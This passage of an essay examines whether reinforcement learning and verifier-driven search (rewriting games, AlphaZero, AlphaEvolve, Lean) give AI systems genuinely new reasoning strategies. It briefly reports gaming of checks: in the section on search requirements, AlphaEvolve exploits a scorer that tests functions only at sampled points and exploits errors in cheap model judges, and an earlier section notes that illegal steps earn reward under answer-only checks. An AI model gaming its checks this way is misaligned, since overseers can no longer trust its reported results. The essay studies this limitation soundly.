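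The study links the bonus's effect to a change in how the model reasoned. On the mathematics problems, ordinary reinforcement learning led to longer chains of calculating and checking, but made the model propose a tentative idea 70% less often and abandon a line of reasoning 80% less often. The bonus reversed much of this decline. Proposing and abandoning ideas might matter more on a hard problem, where the first approach is often wrong, than on the training puzzles. But the direct evidence is thin. On the 16 problems that only the model trained with the bonus solved, the relevant patterns of reasoning appeared in 11 of its 512 attempts.

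Results from 32 attempts per problem cannot establish the study's claim that the gains reflect a higher ceiling on what the model can solve. If a problem's success rate rises from 1 in 200 to 1 in 50, its chance of being solved at least once in 32 attempts rises from 15% to 48%, even if the model has learned no new strategy. Single-attempt accuracy rose only from 1.5% to 3.2%. The study does show that rewards on easily checked puzzles can make a model better at using mathematics it already knows, which a pessimist can accept without giving up the second premise.

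### Possible in principle and reachable at affordable cost

The sceptics have shown that common forms of reinforcement learning, applied to models with up to 32 billion parameters, mostly make models more reliable at problems they could already sometimes solve, and lose some rare successes, but they have not shown that all reinforcement learning has this limit. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current methods and suggest that longer training, better exploration or interaction with an environment over many turns might overcome it. The leading companies train much larger models, and outsiders cannot sample the versions of those models from before reinforcement learning.

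Manufactoria shows that training can succeed even when the base model scores zero on a large sample, if the reward can distinguish better failures from worse ones. Each improvement makes the next one likely enough to appear in the model's attempts. The premise is therefore false when stated as "training strengthens only strategies that the base model produces within a practical number of attempts", at least if fixing a broken plan counts as a new strategy. But PREPEND and OMEGA's transformative tests show that the intermediate steps may not exist, or may not lead to a solution. In OMEGA's tests, the rewards came only from problems that the familiar tactic could solve.

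For an overseer, how often a model finds the right solution matters more than whether it can find it at all. A high pass@k is useful only if someone can pick out the attempt that worked. When nobody can check the answer, one correct solution among 10,000 attempts is almost useless, while a model that is right half the time is a great help. Reweighting could raise the success rate that far, but in the Manufactoria experiment the rewards came from 742 puzzles of the same kind as the test, each with an automatic verifier. An overseer who can check only easy problems would need rewards on those problems to make the right strategy common on hard ones too. There is some evidence that this can work. Several of the models that Yue and colleagues tested had trained on easier mathematics than the Olympiad and AIME problems in the tests, and they still beat their base models with one attempt per problem.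 But such gains can be small or shrink as problems get harder. On the bouncing-ball problems they had nearly vanished by the hard tier, and the model trained on logic puzzles still failed nearly 97% of its attempts at the hard mathematics problems.

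## New strategies built by combining known steps

In the Manufactoria experiment, a model learned to write working programs where its earlier attempts had all failed, but it may already have had the plan and only learned to carry it out. A cleaner test needs a model whose entire training history is known. It also needs a definition of "new", because any procedure a model learns will include steps it could already perform.

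### A rewriting game with a length limit

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) from scratch on a game of rewriting letters. The alphabet has 20 letters, and each can expand into one to three fixed strings. In one version, q can become nd, s can become iq, and a can become qs. A contraction reverses an expansion, so nd contracts to q. The base model's training data contained only random chains of these single steps, never two steps done at once.

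Then came reinforcement learning. The model receives a string and has to contract it to a target letter, writing out each step. Given ndiq and the target a, it can write

ndiq → qiq → qs → a

The reward is 1 if the output has the right format and ends in the target, and 0 otherwise. It does not depend on whether the steps in between are legal.

The output can't exceed 256 tokens. The shortest solution in single steps fits within that limit at level 1, but is one step too long at level 2, two steps too long at level 3, and so on. Training used levels 1 to 3, and the test went up to level 5. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the base model solved 62.5% of the test problems at level 1, 19% at level 2, 6% at level 3, and none of the 32 problems at levels 4 and 5. After training, the model could solve problems at those two levels within 16 attempts.

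The model did this with legal shortcuts. Some carry out successive steps in one move, such as qiq → a, which skips qs. Others carry out independent steps together, such as ndiq → qs. Abdulsalam and colleagues know every rule of the game, so they could check each rewrite to see whether a shortcut was legal. Early in training, most successful solutions used single steps. Shortcuts that merge successive steps began to spread after about 5,000 training iterations and outnumbered single steps by about iteration 12,500. By the end, most of them were repeats of shortcuts the model had used earlier in training.

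The base model's zero at levels 4 and 5 makes the change look larger than it was. The model also failed on more than a third of the level 1 problems, which need no shortcut, partly because it had never practised contracting towards a goal. The higher levels also require a different kind of solution only because of an artificial length limit. With enough room, single steps would solve every problem. Still, training with a reward for final answers produced a working procedure that was not in the pretraining data.

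Shortcuts never became common when the random chains rarely had several contractions in a row. Adding contractions without putting more of them in a row did not help. Apparently, training could merge contractions only if the model already tended to follow one with another.

### Why imitating successes worked less well

Abdulsalam and colleagues also tried rejection fine-tuning, in which the model makes its own attempts and then imitates the ones that earned the reward. Performance rose faster at first but soon levelled off, and it fell furthest behind on the hardest problems. The model produced many rewrites that it had not seen in pretraining, but most of them were illegal.

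GRPO, the method used for the reinforcement learning, also learns from failures. Suppose that n of the G attempts at a problem succeed, and that a particular rewrite appears in k₁ of the successes and k₂ of the failures. In a simplified analysis, GRPO makes the rewrite more common if

k₁/n − k₂/(G − n)

is positive, and less common if it is negative. Say two of four attempts succeed, and an illegal rewrite appears in one success and both failures. The difference is 1/2 − 2/2 = −1/2, so GRPO discourages the rewrite. Rejection fine-tuning throws away the failures and copies the whole successful attempt, including the illegal step. With unlimited samples and very small updates, both methods would push the model in the same direction, so the difference comes from learning from a few attempts at a time.

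An overseer who checks only final answers faces the same problem, since a solution with bad steps earns full reward if its answer is correct. Here the bad steps could be found by checking them against a complete rulebook, but most subjects don't have one.

### Boolean circuits

In the rewriting game, each shortcut is a fixed string, so the model might have only memorised the ones that earned a reward. Abdulsalam and colleagues then tested whether a model could learn a general operation, using Qwen3-4B and the simplification of Boolean circuits, which combine true-or-false inputs through gates. They disguised the gates as meaningless tokens and used supervised fine-tuning to teach the model what each gate does and how to eliminate one gate per step. They then applied reinforcement learning, again with a reward for the final answer and a limit on length.

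Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 39 of 40 circuits that fit within the limit, but it rarely solved longer ones even with 1,024 attempts. Afterwards, with 16 attempts, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits at the four harder levels. A solution counted only if every step was valid, and every success at those levels used at least one shortcut.

The variable names changed from problem to problem, so memorising strings would not have helped. The results for four shortcuts that did not appear in the fine-tuning examples show how far the learning generalised. In the table, ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", ¬ means "not", and ⊕ is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

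| Shortcut | Required in training | Correct uses on test circuits |
|---|---|---|
| X ⊕ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X ∧ (Y ⊕ ¬Y) → X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X ∨ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X ∧ Y) ∨ X → X | No | 0 of 11 |

In the third shortcut, as in the first two, the bracket has a constant value and drops out, so the model could extend what it had learned to a similar case. The fourth, the absorption law, works for a different reason, and the model never used it. Absorption is a textbook identity, so this also suggests that the model wasn't just recalling Boolean algebra from pretraining.

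### From two functions to four

In an earlier study, *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a larger model and a more familiar form of combination, nesting one function inside another. They taught 25 string-changing functions, each with a meaningless name, to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One removes repeated neighbouring letters and another reverses the string, so applying both to "tiheass" gives "tiheas" and then "saehit". The model then practised nested pairs of some of the functions through reinforcement learning and was tested on nestings of the others.

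Training on pairs of nested functions raised accuracy on three nested functions from 5% to about 30%, and on four from 1% to 15%. Rejection fine-tuning on the same pairs again did worse, never exceeding 2.6% on three functions. Training on single functions raised accuracy on single functions to about 90%, but left it below 25% on pairs and near zero on longer combinations. Yuan and colleagues suggest that a similar lack of practice at combining explains the small gains that Sun and colleagues found on OMEGA's combined problems.

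On problems with five nested functions, the trained model beat the base model by 4 points when each had one attempt per problem, and by about 25 points when each had 1,024 attempts. In the studies that suggest training only reweights existing solutions, the base model caught up when given more attempts. Yuan and colleagues argue that those studies used problems the base models could already solve, which left little incentive to learn anything new.

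Practice with strings even helped on Countdown, a puzzle where players combine given numbers to reach a target. On puzzles with three numbers, the model with string practice was 35% accurate, compared with 17% for a model without it. The practice helped only when the model had also been taught the puzzle's basic arithmetic steps.

It is less clear that nesting was new to the model. Llama had seen a lot of code in pretraining, and code is full of nested functions. In more than half of its failures on problems with three functions, the model ignored the nesting, for example by working out only one function. It had just trained on about 116,000 single-function examples, which may have taught it to expect only one. Reinforcement learning on pairs of functions eliminated this error, but it may partly have been undoing a habit from that earlier training.

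### New skills or more reliable steps

Doing each step more reliably can also improve performance on long problems. If each of ten independent steps becomes 95% reliable instead of 50%, the chance of getting all ten right rises from about 0.1% to about 60%.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, tested this with four invented notations, including one for turns of a Rubik's cube. They trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models only on single operations, then gave them problems that required two to five operations. Of the problems a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training, it solved 22.6% at least an eighth of the time after training. Its average success rate on those was 60%. The success rate on a whole problem also correlated with the product of the success rates on its steps (0.69 to 0.96).

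Wang and colleagues count this as a new capability because they define capability by which problems a model can solve in practice. If a solution strategy is defined as a plan, however, the models did not learn a new one, because they still worked through the operations in order, only with fewer mistakes. The training also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some single operations they had mastered.

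Why did practice on single steps carry over here but not in the string experiment? Probably because a chain of operations in one notation can be worked through like a long sum, so the models already knew the plan. Reliable steps are not enough when the situations inside a long problem differ from those in practice. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* expresses this as a bound:

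chance of failing the whole task ≤ C × ε

Here ε is the error rate on single steps, and C measures how poorly the practice covers the situations that arise in the whole task. For a ten-step task, C is at least 10, so even with ideal practice, a 1% error rate guarantees only that the model fails no more than 10% of the time. If the task often leads to situations that were rare in practice, C can be so large that the bound guarantees nothing. In one test, models practised single steps of building a segment tree, a data structure that merges results from separate branches. They were almost perfect at those steps, but their accuracy on whole trees soon fell to near zero as the trees grew.

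### How far combination reaches

Practice at combining a few steps can also help models combine more steps in ordinary mathematics. In *Composition-RL* (2026), models trained on pairs of problems in which the second depends on the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, a 30-billion-parameter model scored 78%, compared with 58% after training without such pairs. A harness, which is software that splits a task into separate model calls, can extend this further. According to *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, a model trained on short tasks inside a harness could handle versions 2 to 64 times as long, because each call still resembled something the model could already do.

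But training needs some initial success at combining steps. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on chains of three to five arithmetic puzzles. This did not help, although the model had already learned to solve the individual puzzles. The same training helped a great deal when the model's earlier fine-tuning had included some chains of two puzzles. They note that this result is in tension with the string experiment.

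*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) offers a way to reconcile the two by separating a model's ability to perform each step from its chance of producing a complete solution during training. In Qu's experiments, models that performed every step reliably still failed to learn when they never produced a complete solution, and a modest amount of supervised practice at combining steps fixed this. The Llama model could already nest two functions occasionally, so it had successes to learn from. The Qwen model started with chains of at least three parts and may have had none.

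The shape of a combination matters as well as its length. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) removed every Countdown puzzle of the form A/B + C from training, along with its four-number extensions. The model still learned to solve them. The base model could write such expressions but rarely did so for the right puzzles.

Expressions like A/(B − C/D) were harder. The well-known puzzle of making 24 from 3, 3, 8 and 8 has this form:

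8 / (3 − 8/3) = 24

A solver who writes this from left to right must decide to divide 8 before working out that the divisor is 1/3. A trained model with 1.5 billion parameters answered correctly 61% of the time when it divided one number by a combination of the other three, and 88% of the time when it divided one pair by the other. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the figures were 80% and 91%.

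### Whether a combination counts as new

Every formal proof, including those nobody has found, is a combination of known inference steps. If combining known steps meant that a model had no new strategies, then no mathematician would have new strategies either. Saying that a model "only combines known steps" therefore rules out a strategy only if we specify the *grain*, meaning the size of the steps that count as known.

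The same is true of the pessimist's second premise, that training strengthens only what a model already produces. The premise may be true of single steps, but that would not rule out new strategies, because enough single steps can make up any strategy. It would be a serious limit if it applied to complete solutions, but the rewriting game is strong evidence against this for any practical number of attempts.

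Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, define a step as one of 119 listed operations on coloured grids. They call a two-step program irreducible if no shorter program does the same thing. Rotating a grid and then recolouring it is irreducible, but flipping it vertically and then horizontally is reducible because the list includes rotation by 180 degrees. After fine-tuning on irreducible programs, a model with 8 billion parameters solved 18.3% of new two-step problems, compared with 0.6% after fine-tuning on reducible ones. If the list did not include the rotation, the two flips would be irreducible, so whether a combination is new still depends on what the solver can already do in one step.

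Merging steps can also make solutions easier to find. There are about 200 million ways to choose four operations in order from a list of 119. If a solver adds 100 useful pairs to the list as single moves, a solution that consists of two of those pairs is one of about 48,000 two-move sequences. The added moves don't make any new solutions possible, but they let an ordinary search find some that it couldn't practically find before.

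However, the shortcuts in these experiments only shorten known procedures. The move qiq → a saves a line and uses the same 20 letters, whereas the substitution x = t − 2/t, which solved the quintic equation earlier, introduces an unknown that the problem never mentions. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) argues that a new basic concept not only compresses familiar patterns but also lets people think of patterns they could not have considered before. None of the experiments on combination shows a model doing this. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new patterns of reasoning emerge in theirs. Models that had learned only to work forwards through a puzzle stalled at about 60%, and those that had learned only to work backwards stalled at about 50%. A model that had learned both methods reached at least 95% by matching the method to the puzzle.

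However, shortcuts and new concepts are not sharply distinct. In logic, an explicit definition is also an abbreviation. One can replace the new term everywhere with its definition and the proof still works, though it may become much longer. It is more useful to distinguish shortcuts from new concepts by how a solver could find them. The model could find qiq → a by merging steps it already took one after the other. Nobody could find x = t − 2/t by shortening a solution from the rational root test, because the test never produces a solution to that equation. The experiments therefore weaken the second premise for strategies that can develop from partial success with familiar methods, but they provide little evidence about problems on which those methods have no success.

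## Search against an automatic verifier in games, algorithms and constructions

Imitating worked solutions won't teach a model a strategy that nobody has used, however many solutions it trains on. An automatic verifier avoids this limit because it scores a result regardless of how it was reached. In Go, for example, the player who holds more of the board wins, whether the winning moves look conventional or strange.

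However, a verifier only scores candidates, so another part of the system has to propose them and use the scores to propose better ones. Game-playing programs do this by retraining a neural network on the results of its own games. In program search, a language model edits the programs that have scored best so far.

### How self-play promotes an unlikely move

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go in 2017 without any human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a neural network with parameters θ that takes a board position s and gives two outputs:

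(p, v) = f_θ(s)

Here p assigns a probability to each possible move, and v predicts the result for the player whose turn it is, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. In the terms used earlier, an evaluator produces v.

Before each move, the program explores possible continuations in a tree search, with 1,600 simulations per move during training. Each simulation starts from the current position and repeatedly picks the move a with the highest value of

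Q(s, a) + U(s, a)

until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined. The network then estimates v for that position, and the search updates Q for every move along the path. Q(s, a) is the average of all the estimates found so far by playing a. The other term is

U(s, a) = c × P(s, a) × √(Σ N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

P(s, a) is the network's probability for the move, N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried it, the sum runs over all moves b in that position, and the constant c sets how much the search explores. U is large for moves to which the network gives a high probability and which the search has rarely tried. As a move's count grows, its U shrinks and the choice depends more on Q.

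Suppose c is 1 and the search has tried moves from a position 400 times, so the square root is 20. A conventional move has a probability of 0.5, 300 tries and a Q of 0.10. Its U is 0.5 × 20 / 301, or about 0.03, which brings its total to 0.13. An odd move has a probability of 0.0001 and no tries. Its Q starts at 0 and its U is 0.002, so the search does not try it.

To keep the search from overlooking such moves, self-play mixes random noise into the network's probabilities at the current position, giving the noise a weight of one quarter. If the noise raises the unusual move's probability to 0.01, its U becomes 0.2 and the search tries it. U then falls to 0.1, but if the resulting position looks good, with a v of 0.3 for the player who made the move, the total is 0.4 and the search continues to explore the move.

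The program then plays a move, favouring those that the search tried most often. At the end of the game, the rules determine the result z, and training adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − π · log p

where π is the share of tries that each move received. (A further term keeps the parameters small.) The first part pulls v towards the real result. The second pulls p towards the search's preferences, which are usually better than the network's own. The next search starts from the improved network, so an odd move that worked well no longer depends on lucky noise.

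### Move 37 and the programs that followed

The original AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, learned first from thousands of human expert games and then improved by playing against versions of itself, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*. Its most famous move was the 37th of the second game. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, recalls that commentators at first took it for a mistake, but about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. Fan Hui, a professional whom AlphaGo had beaten the year before, explains on Google Arts & Culture that AlphaGo calculated a one in ten thousand chance that a human player would choose the move.

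That number is easy to overinterpret because it is one program's estimate of what people play. A Go board has up to 361 legal moves, many of them so bad that people almost never choose them. Move 37 was remarkable because it was both unlikely and good. It was not beyond people, since Lee won the fourth game with his 78th move, to which Google DeepMind assigns the same odds.

Changes in how professionals play are better evidence that AlphaGo had new strategies. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) describes an early corner invasion that textbooks had long advised against, because the usual follow-up secures the corner but gives the opponent too much influence over the rest of the board. AlphaGo invaded but left out most of the follow-up. Within about a year of the Lee match, at least one professional had tried this shortened version in an official game, and Kim Jiseok, one of Korea's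 best players, had won a tournament game with another of AlphaGo's sequences.

AlphaGo Zero showed that the human games were unnecessary. It started with random moves, played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, and then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. A larger network, trained for 40 days, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which used the same algorithm but had started by learning from human games. Tree search was still important after training. The finished program was rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

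Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict moves in a collection of human games. It correctly predicted 54.3% of professionals' moves, against 49.0% for the self-taught network, but the self-taught player was beating it within a day. The self-taught player rediscovered many of the corner sequences that professionals use and eventually preferred variations that nobody had known. It learned ladders, a way of capturing stones that beginners learn almost at once, only late in its training.

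AlphaZero applied nearly the same algorithm to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), it overtook Stockfish, then a champion chess program, after four hours of training, though with 5,000 specialised processors generating games. In a 100-game match at a minute per move, the fully trained AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It did so while examining far fewer positions, 80,000 per second to Stockfish's 70 million.

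These programs are strong evidence against the pessimist's second premise, that training strengthens only strategies the model already produces, because a network playing at random would practically never produce an expert's opening. But self-play is not easy-to-hard transfer, since DeepMind trained each program on the full game it was meant to play, with an exact result at the end of each game.

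### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

An overseer might want to learn the strategies a machine has found. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) extracted ideas from AlphaZero's network and taught them to four chess grandmasters.

They looked for positions where AlphaZero's search preferred one line of play to another. At each step t of the preferred line, the network's internal activations form a list of numbers, z_t⁺, and the rejected line gives a similar list, z_t⁻. They defined a concept as the sparsest list of weights w for which

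w · z_t⁺ ≥ w · z_t⁻

at every step, so that the concept is at least as strongly present throughout the line AlphaZero chose. (For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed.) They discarded concepts that human games already seemed to contain. They also discarded any that did not help a second AI system play better after it had studied examples.

Each grandmaster attempted puzzles based on three or four of the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

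| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

With four puzzles per concept, these percentages correspond to 13 correct answers out of 52 before the lesson and 24 out of 52 after it. All four players improved, but there were few players and puzzles, the second set of puzzles may have been easier, and no comparison group practised without AlphaZero's solutions. The players may also have simply learned to distrust the natural move. In the journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) say only that the results "suggest" an improvement.

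One puzzle shows what the players had to learn. The grandmaster developed White's bishop directly to e3, a good square. AlphaZero first puts the bishop on g5, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreats it to e3. The advanced pawn weakens the position around Black's king, and in one continuation that weakness justifies a queen sacrifice that would otherwise lose. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four new ones after it.

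Schut and colleagues find that AlphaZero's concepts often combine known chess ideas, such as provoking a pawn with a bishop or sacrificing a queen, in ways that go against the usual principles. As in the rewriting game, whether these combinations are new strategies depends on how finely we distinguish strategies. In the final round, grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose a different one, which suggests that even an expert who can think of an unfamiliar move may find it hard to judge. DeepSeek-R1 made a similar mistake on the octagon problem when it listed the right approach and rejected it.

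### Matrix multiplication as a game

AlphaZero's method also works on problems that can be turned into games, and multiplying matrices is one. The top-right entry in the product of two 2 by 2 matrices, with rows (a, b), (c, d) and (e, f), (g, h), is af + bh. All four entries together take eight multiplications in the ordinary way. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. For the top-right entry, he adds two products:

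a(f − h) + (a + b)h = af + bh

The unwanted terms, −ah and ah, cancel. This still takes two multiplications, but each product is reused in another entry, so the method needs one fewer multiplication overall. A 4 by 4 matrix is a 2 by 2 arrangement of 2 by 2 blocks, so applying the method to the blocks and again within them takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64.

*Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) turned the search for such tricks into a single-player game, played by a system called AlphaTensor. The board is a three-dimensional array of numbers that records which products belong in which entries. For 4 by 4 matrices it has 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 cells, of which 64 contain a 1 and the rest a 0. Each move subtracts a pattern that corresponds to one multiplication, and the game ends when every cell is 0,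 so shorter games give algorithms with fewer multiplications. A finished game proves that the algorithm works, because the subtracted patterns add up exactly to the original array.

AlphaTensor beat the best known methods for multiplying matrices of many sizes. For 4 by 4 matrices it found a method that uses 47 multiplications, but the method works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. The record for ordinary numbers stayed at 49.

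### Searching through programs

Program search starts with a few simple programs. The system runs each one, scores its output, and shows some of the better programs to a language model, which writes modified versions. The system scores these versions and uses the best as examples in the next round. The language model does not need to change, because the improvements accumulate in the programs.

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) applied FunSearch, the first well-known system of this kind, to the cap set problem. The problem concerns strings of length n made from the digits 0, 1 and 2. Three different strings form a line if, in every position, their digits are either all the same or all different, as in 00, 11 and 22. A cap set is a collection of these strings that contains no line, and the problem is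 to find the largest one.

The strings without a 2 form a simple cap set, because three strings on a line must have three different values in some position, and these strings use only two digits. For n = 8 this set has 2^8 = 256 strings. Mathematicians had found a cap set of 496 strings, and FunSearch found one of 512. Its language model wrote a short function that ranked all 6,561 strings, and a fixed program went down the ranking, adding each string that didn't complete a line.

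In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) explain why it can be easier to search for a program that generates an object than for the object itself. Suppose someone wants a network of 50 points with as many links as possible but no triangles and no loops of length four. Changing one link at a time often leads to a messy network that no single change improves. The best network is highly symmetrical, and a short program can describe it. Most of the messy networks have no short description, so a search through short programs skips them.

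FunSearch evolved one function of 10 to 20 lines and needed millions of samples from a small language model. AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's 2025 successor, can evolve files of several hundred lines in any programming language, needs only thousands of samples, and benefits from stronger language models.

It can also evolve programs that search for an object instead of describing one. Each program gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far, and is scored on the quality of its final object. One slow request to the language model can start a search through millions of candidates. Programs that search broadly tend to score best early on, and later ones specialise in fine adjustments.

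AlphaEvolve's best-known result is an algorithm that multiplies 4 by 4 matrices with complex entries in 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), this was the first improvement for general number systems since 1969. Within weeks, *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) gave a version without complex numbers. When the method is applied repeatedly to multiply larger N by N matrices, the number of multiplications grows as N^2.792, compared with N^2.807 for Strassen's method. For matrices with 1,024 rows, that saves about 10% of the multiplications. Methods with much smaller exponents were already known, but they are impractical at ordinary sizes. The result matters here mainly because many people had spent half a century looking for such an algorithm.

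### Sixty-seven problems

A single success doesn't show how often a method works. Georgiev and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory and reported the failures as well. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most of them and improved on it in several.

One of the improvements concerns Kakeya sets. Take a three-dimensional grid with p points along each side, where p is prime and lines that leave one side re-enter on the opposite side. A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction, and the question is how few points it can have. AlphaEvolve had to write a program that works for many values of p at once, and it found sets with at most

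p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points whenever p leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 4. For p = 5, that is 53 of the 125 points. The first two terms match the previous record, so the improvement is only in the smaller terms. Deep Think, another Google system, proved the formula, and a third system, AlphaProof, turned the proof into one that a computer could check.

In four dimensions, AlphaEvolve's construction was close to one in the literature, although nobody had given it that paper. In a related problem, on Nikodym sets, it proposed complicated surfaces that Deep Think struggled to analyse. Building on this idea, the researchers replaced the surfaces with simpler ones and a probabilistic argument, and got a better result than any known before.

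The list also includes the tiling problem that the language models failed to solve at the 2025 Olympiad. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) notes that AlphaEvolve found an optimal arrangement. A program can count tiles and check that they don't overlap, so a system can improve a tiling step by step. Contestants had no such feedback and also needed a proof.

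Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding constructions that are within reach of current mathematics but that nobody has had time to find, usually by combining standard ideas. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need deep new insights. The experiments on combining known steps had similar results, but AlphaEvolve was tested on problems that mattered to mathematicians.

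People also contributed more than the word "autonomous" suggests. AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert in the problem wrote the instructions, and it tended to keep the gist of the advice it received. Its language model had also learned from human mathematics, so it did not start from nothing as AlphaZero did. The verifier removed only the need for an example of the particular construction.

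*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) cites several similar systems from late 2025 and early 2026, including AdaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, which was designed to need fewer samples. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) uses an open-source relative of AlphaEvolve to look for grids of zeros and ones with as many ones as possible but no forbidden block. It contrasts this approach with TTT-Discover, which also retrains the language model on the problem being solved, making program search more like AlphaZero.

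General-purpose models have also produced constructions. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that in August 2026, three researchers working with Anthropic's Claude announced Hadamard matrices of all twelve sizes below 2000 for which none was known. A Hadamard matrix has entries of 1 and −1, and any two of its rows agree in exactly half their positions. The smallest of the twelve has 668 rows, and a computer can check it by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows.

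### What the search needs

All these successes had a check that was fast and exact. It must be fast because the search may need to test thousands or millions of candidates. If testing one candidate takes a month in a laboratory, neither self-play nor program search is practical in this form. It must be exact because the search will select a candidate that exploits a flaw in the check as readily as one that solves the problem.

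Georgiev and colleagues ran into this repeatedly. In some problems a function had to be positive everywhere, but the scorer tested it only at a finite number of points, and AlphaEvolve found candidates that exploited the gaps. For example, suppose a scorer tests x from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The function cos(200πx) equals 1 at every test point but falls to −1 halfway between them. AlphaEvolve also exploited unreliable answers from cheap language models in set-ups that used them. When an evaluator replaces a verifier, the search can therefore find candidates that score well only because of the evaluator's mistakes.

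The score should also reward partial progress. One of the 67 problems asks for an arrangement of cylinders in which each touches all the others. A score based on the distances between cylinders worked better and faster than the obvious one, the number of cylinders that touch, which stays the same however close two cylinders get without touching. An all-or-nothing score can stop progress altogether, as it did for ordinary GRPO on the Manufactoria puzzles.

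AlphaGo Zero learned Go only from wins and losses, but self-play supplied the gradation that partial credit provides elsewhere. A random player almost never beats a champion, but it beats another random player about half the time. Because the opponent improves along with the program, the program nearly always has both wins and losses to learn from. Most mathematical problems have no opponent of adjustable strength. Partial credit also has risks, and Georgiev and colleagues sometimes had to redesign a score because it drew the search towards trivial solutions.

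Finally, the search space has to contain the new strategy. AlphaTensor could use only coefficients from a fixed, finite list. If that list contains only whole numbers, the search can never produce an algorithm with complex coefficients, such as the one AlphaEvolve first found. Liu similarly says that AlphaEvolve and related systems search a narrow space that people have fixed in advance. AlphaGo found new ways to play Go, but Hassabis thinks true invention would mean creating a game as deep as Go.

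A search can also miss a strategy that its search space contains. In one of the Nikodym problems, the goal is to find a set that leaves out as many points as possible from a plane of q² points, where q is the square of a prime. For every point of the plane, the set must contain all the other points on some line through that point. Known sets leave out about q^1.5 points. On its own, AlphaEvolve found only sets that leave out a number of points proportional to q log q. If we ignore constant factors, for q = 10,201 that is about 94,000 points instead of 1,030,000.

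The researchers then ran it again and told it that sets as good as the known ones were possible, without saying how to build them. Its results improved immediately, and it eventually found several constructions of that quality. Both runs could search the same kinds of program, so the first run failed because it didn't reach the right ones.

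## Search against a proof checker

A program can check a tiling or a cap set by examining the object, but most theorems are not about one object. For example, the claim that n² + n is even for every whole number n covers infinitely many cases, so no computer can try them all. But a computer can check a proof of the claim if someone writes the steps in a language it can process. A *proof checker* is a program that does this, and most recent AI provers use one called Lean.

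### What Lean checks

In Lean, definitions, theorems and proofs are all code. The theorem to prove is the first *goal*, and the user applies *tactics*, small proof steps that either close a goal or replace it with others. One tactic splits the goal about n² + n in two, one for n = 2k and one for n = 2k + 1. Algebra closes both:

4k² + 2k = 2(2k² + k)

4k² + 6k + 2 = 2(2k² + 3k + 1)

The proof is finished when no goals remain. A small core program, the kernel, checks the result, so nobody has to trust the tactics.

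Another proof uses induction. The claim holds for n = 0, and going from n to n + 1 adds 2(n + 1), which is even. Lean accepts both proofs, and would accept any other valid one. It checks proofs by fixed rules of logic, so the pessimist's third premise, that evaluators trained on familiar strategies cannot judge unfamiliar ones, does not apply to it. The Harmonic team's *Aristotle* (2025) gives an example from the company's prover, also called Aristotle. On the 2025 Olympiad problem about lines through a triangle of points, people use the obvious fact that a line crosses at most two sides of a triangle. This fact is awkward to state in Lean, and Aristotle instead found an algebraic proof about permutations that leave nothing in its original place.

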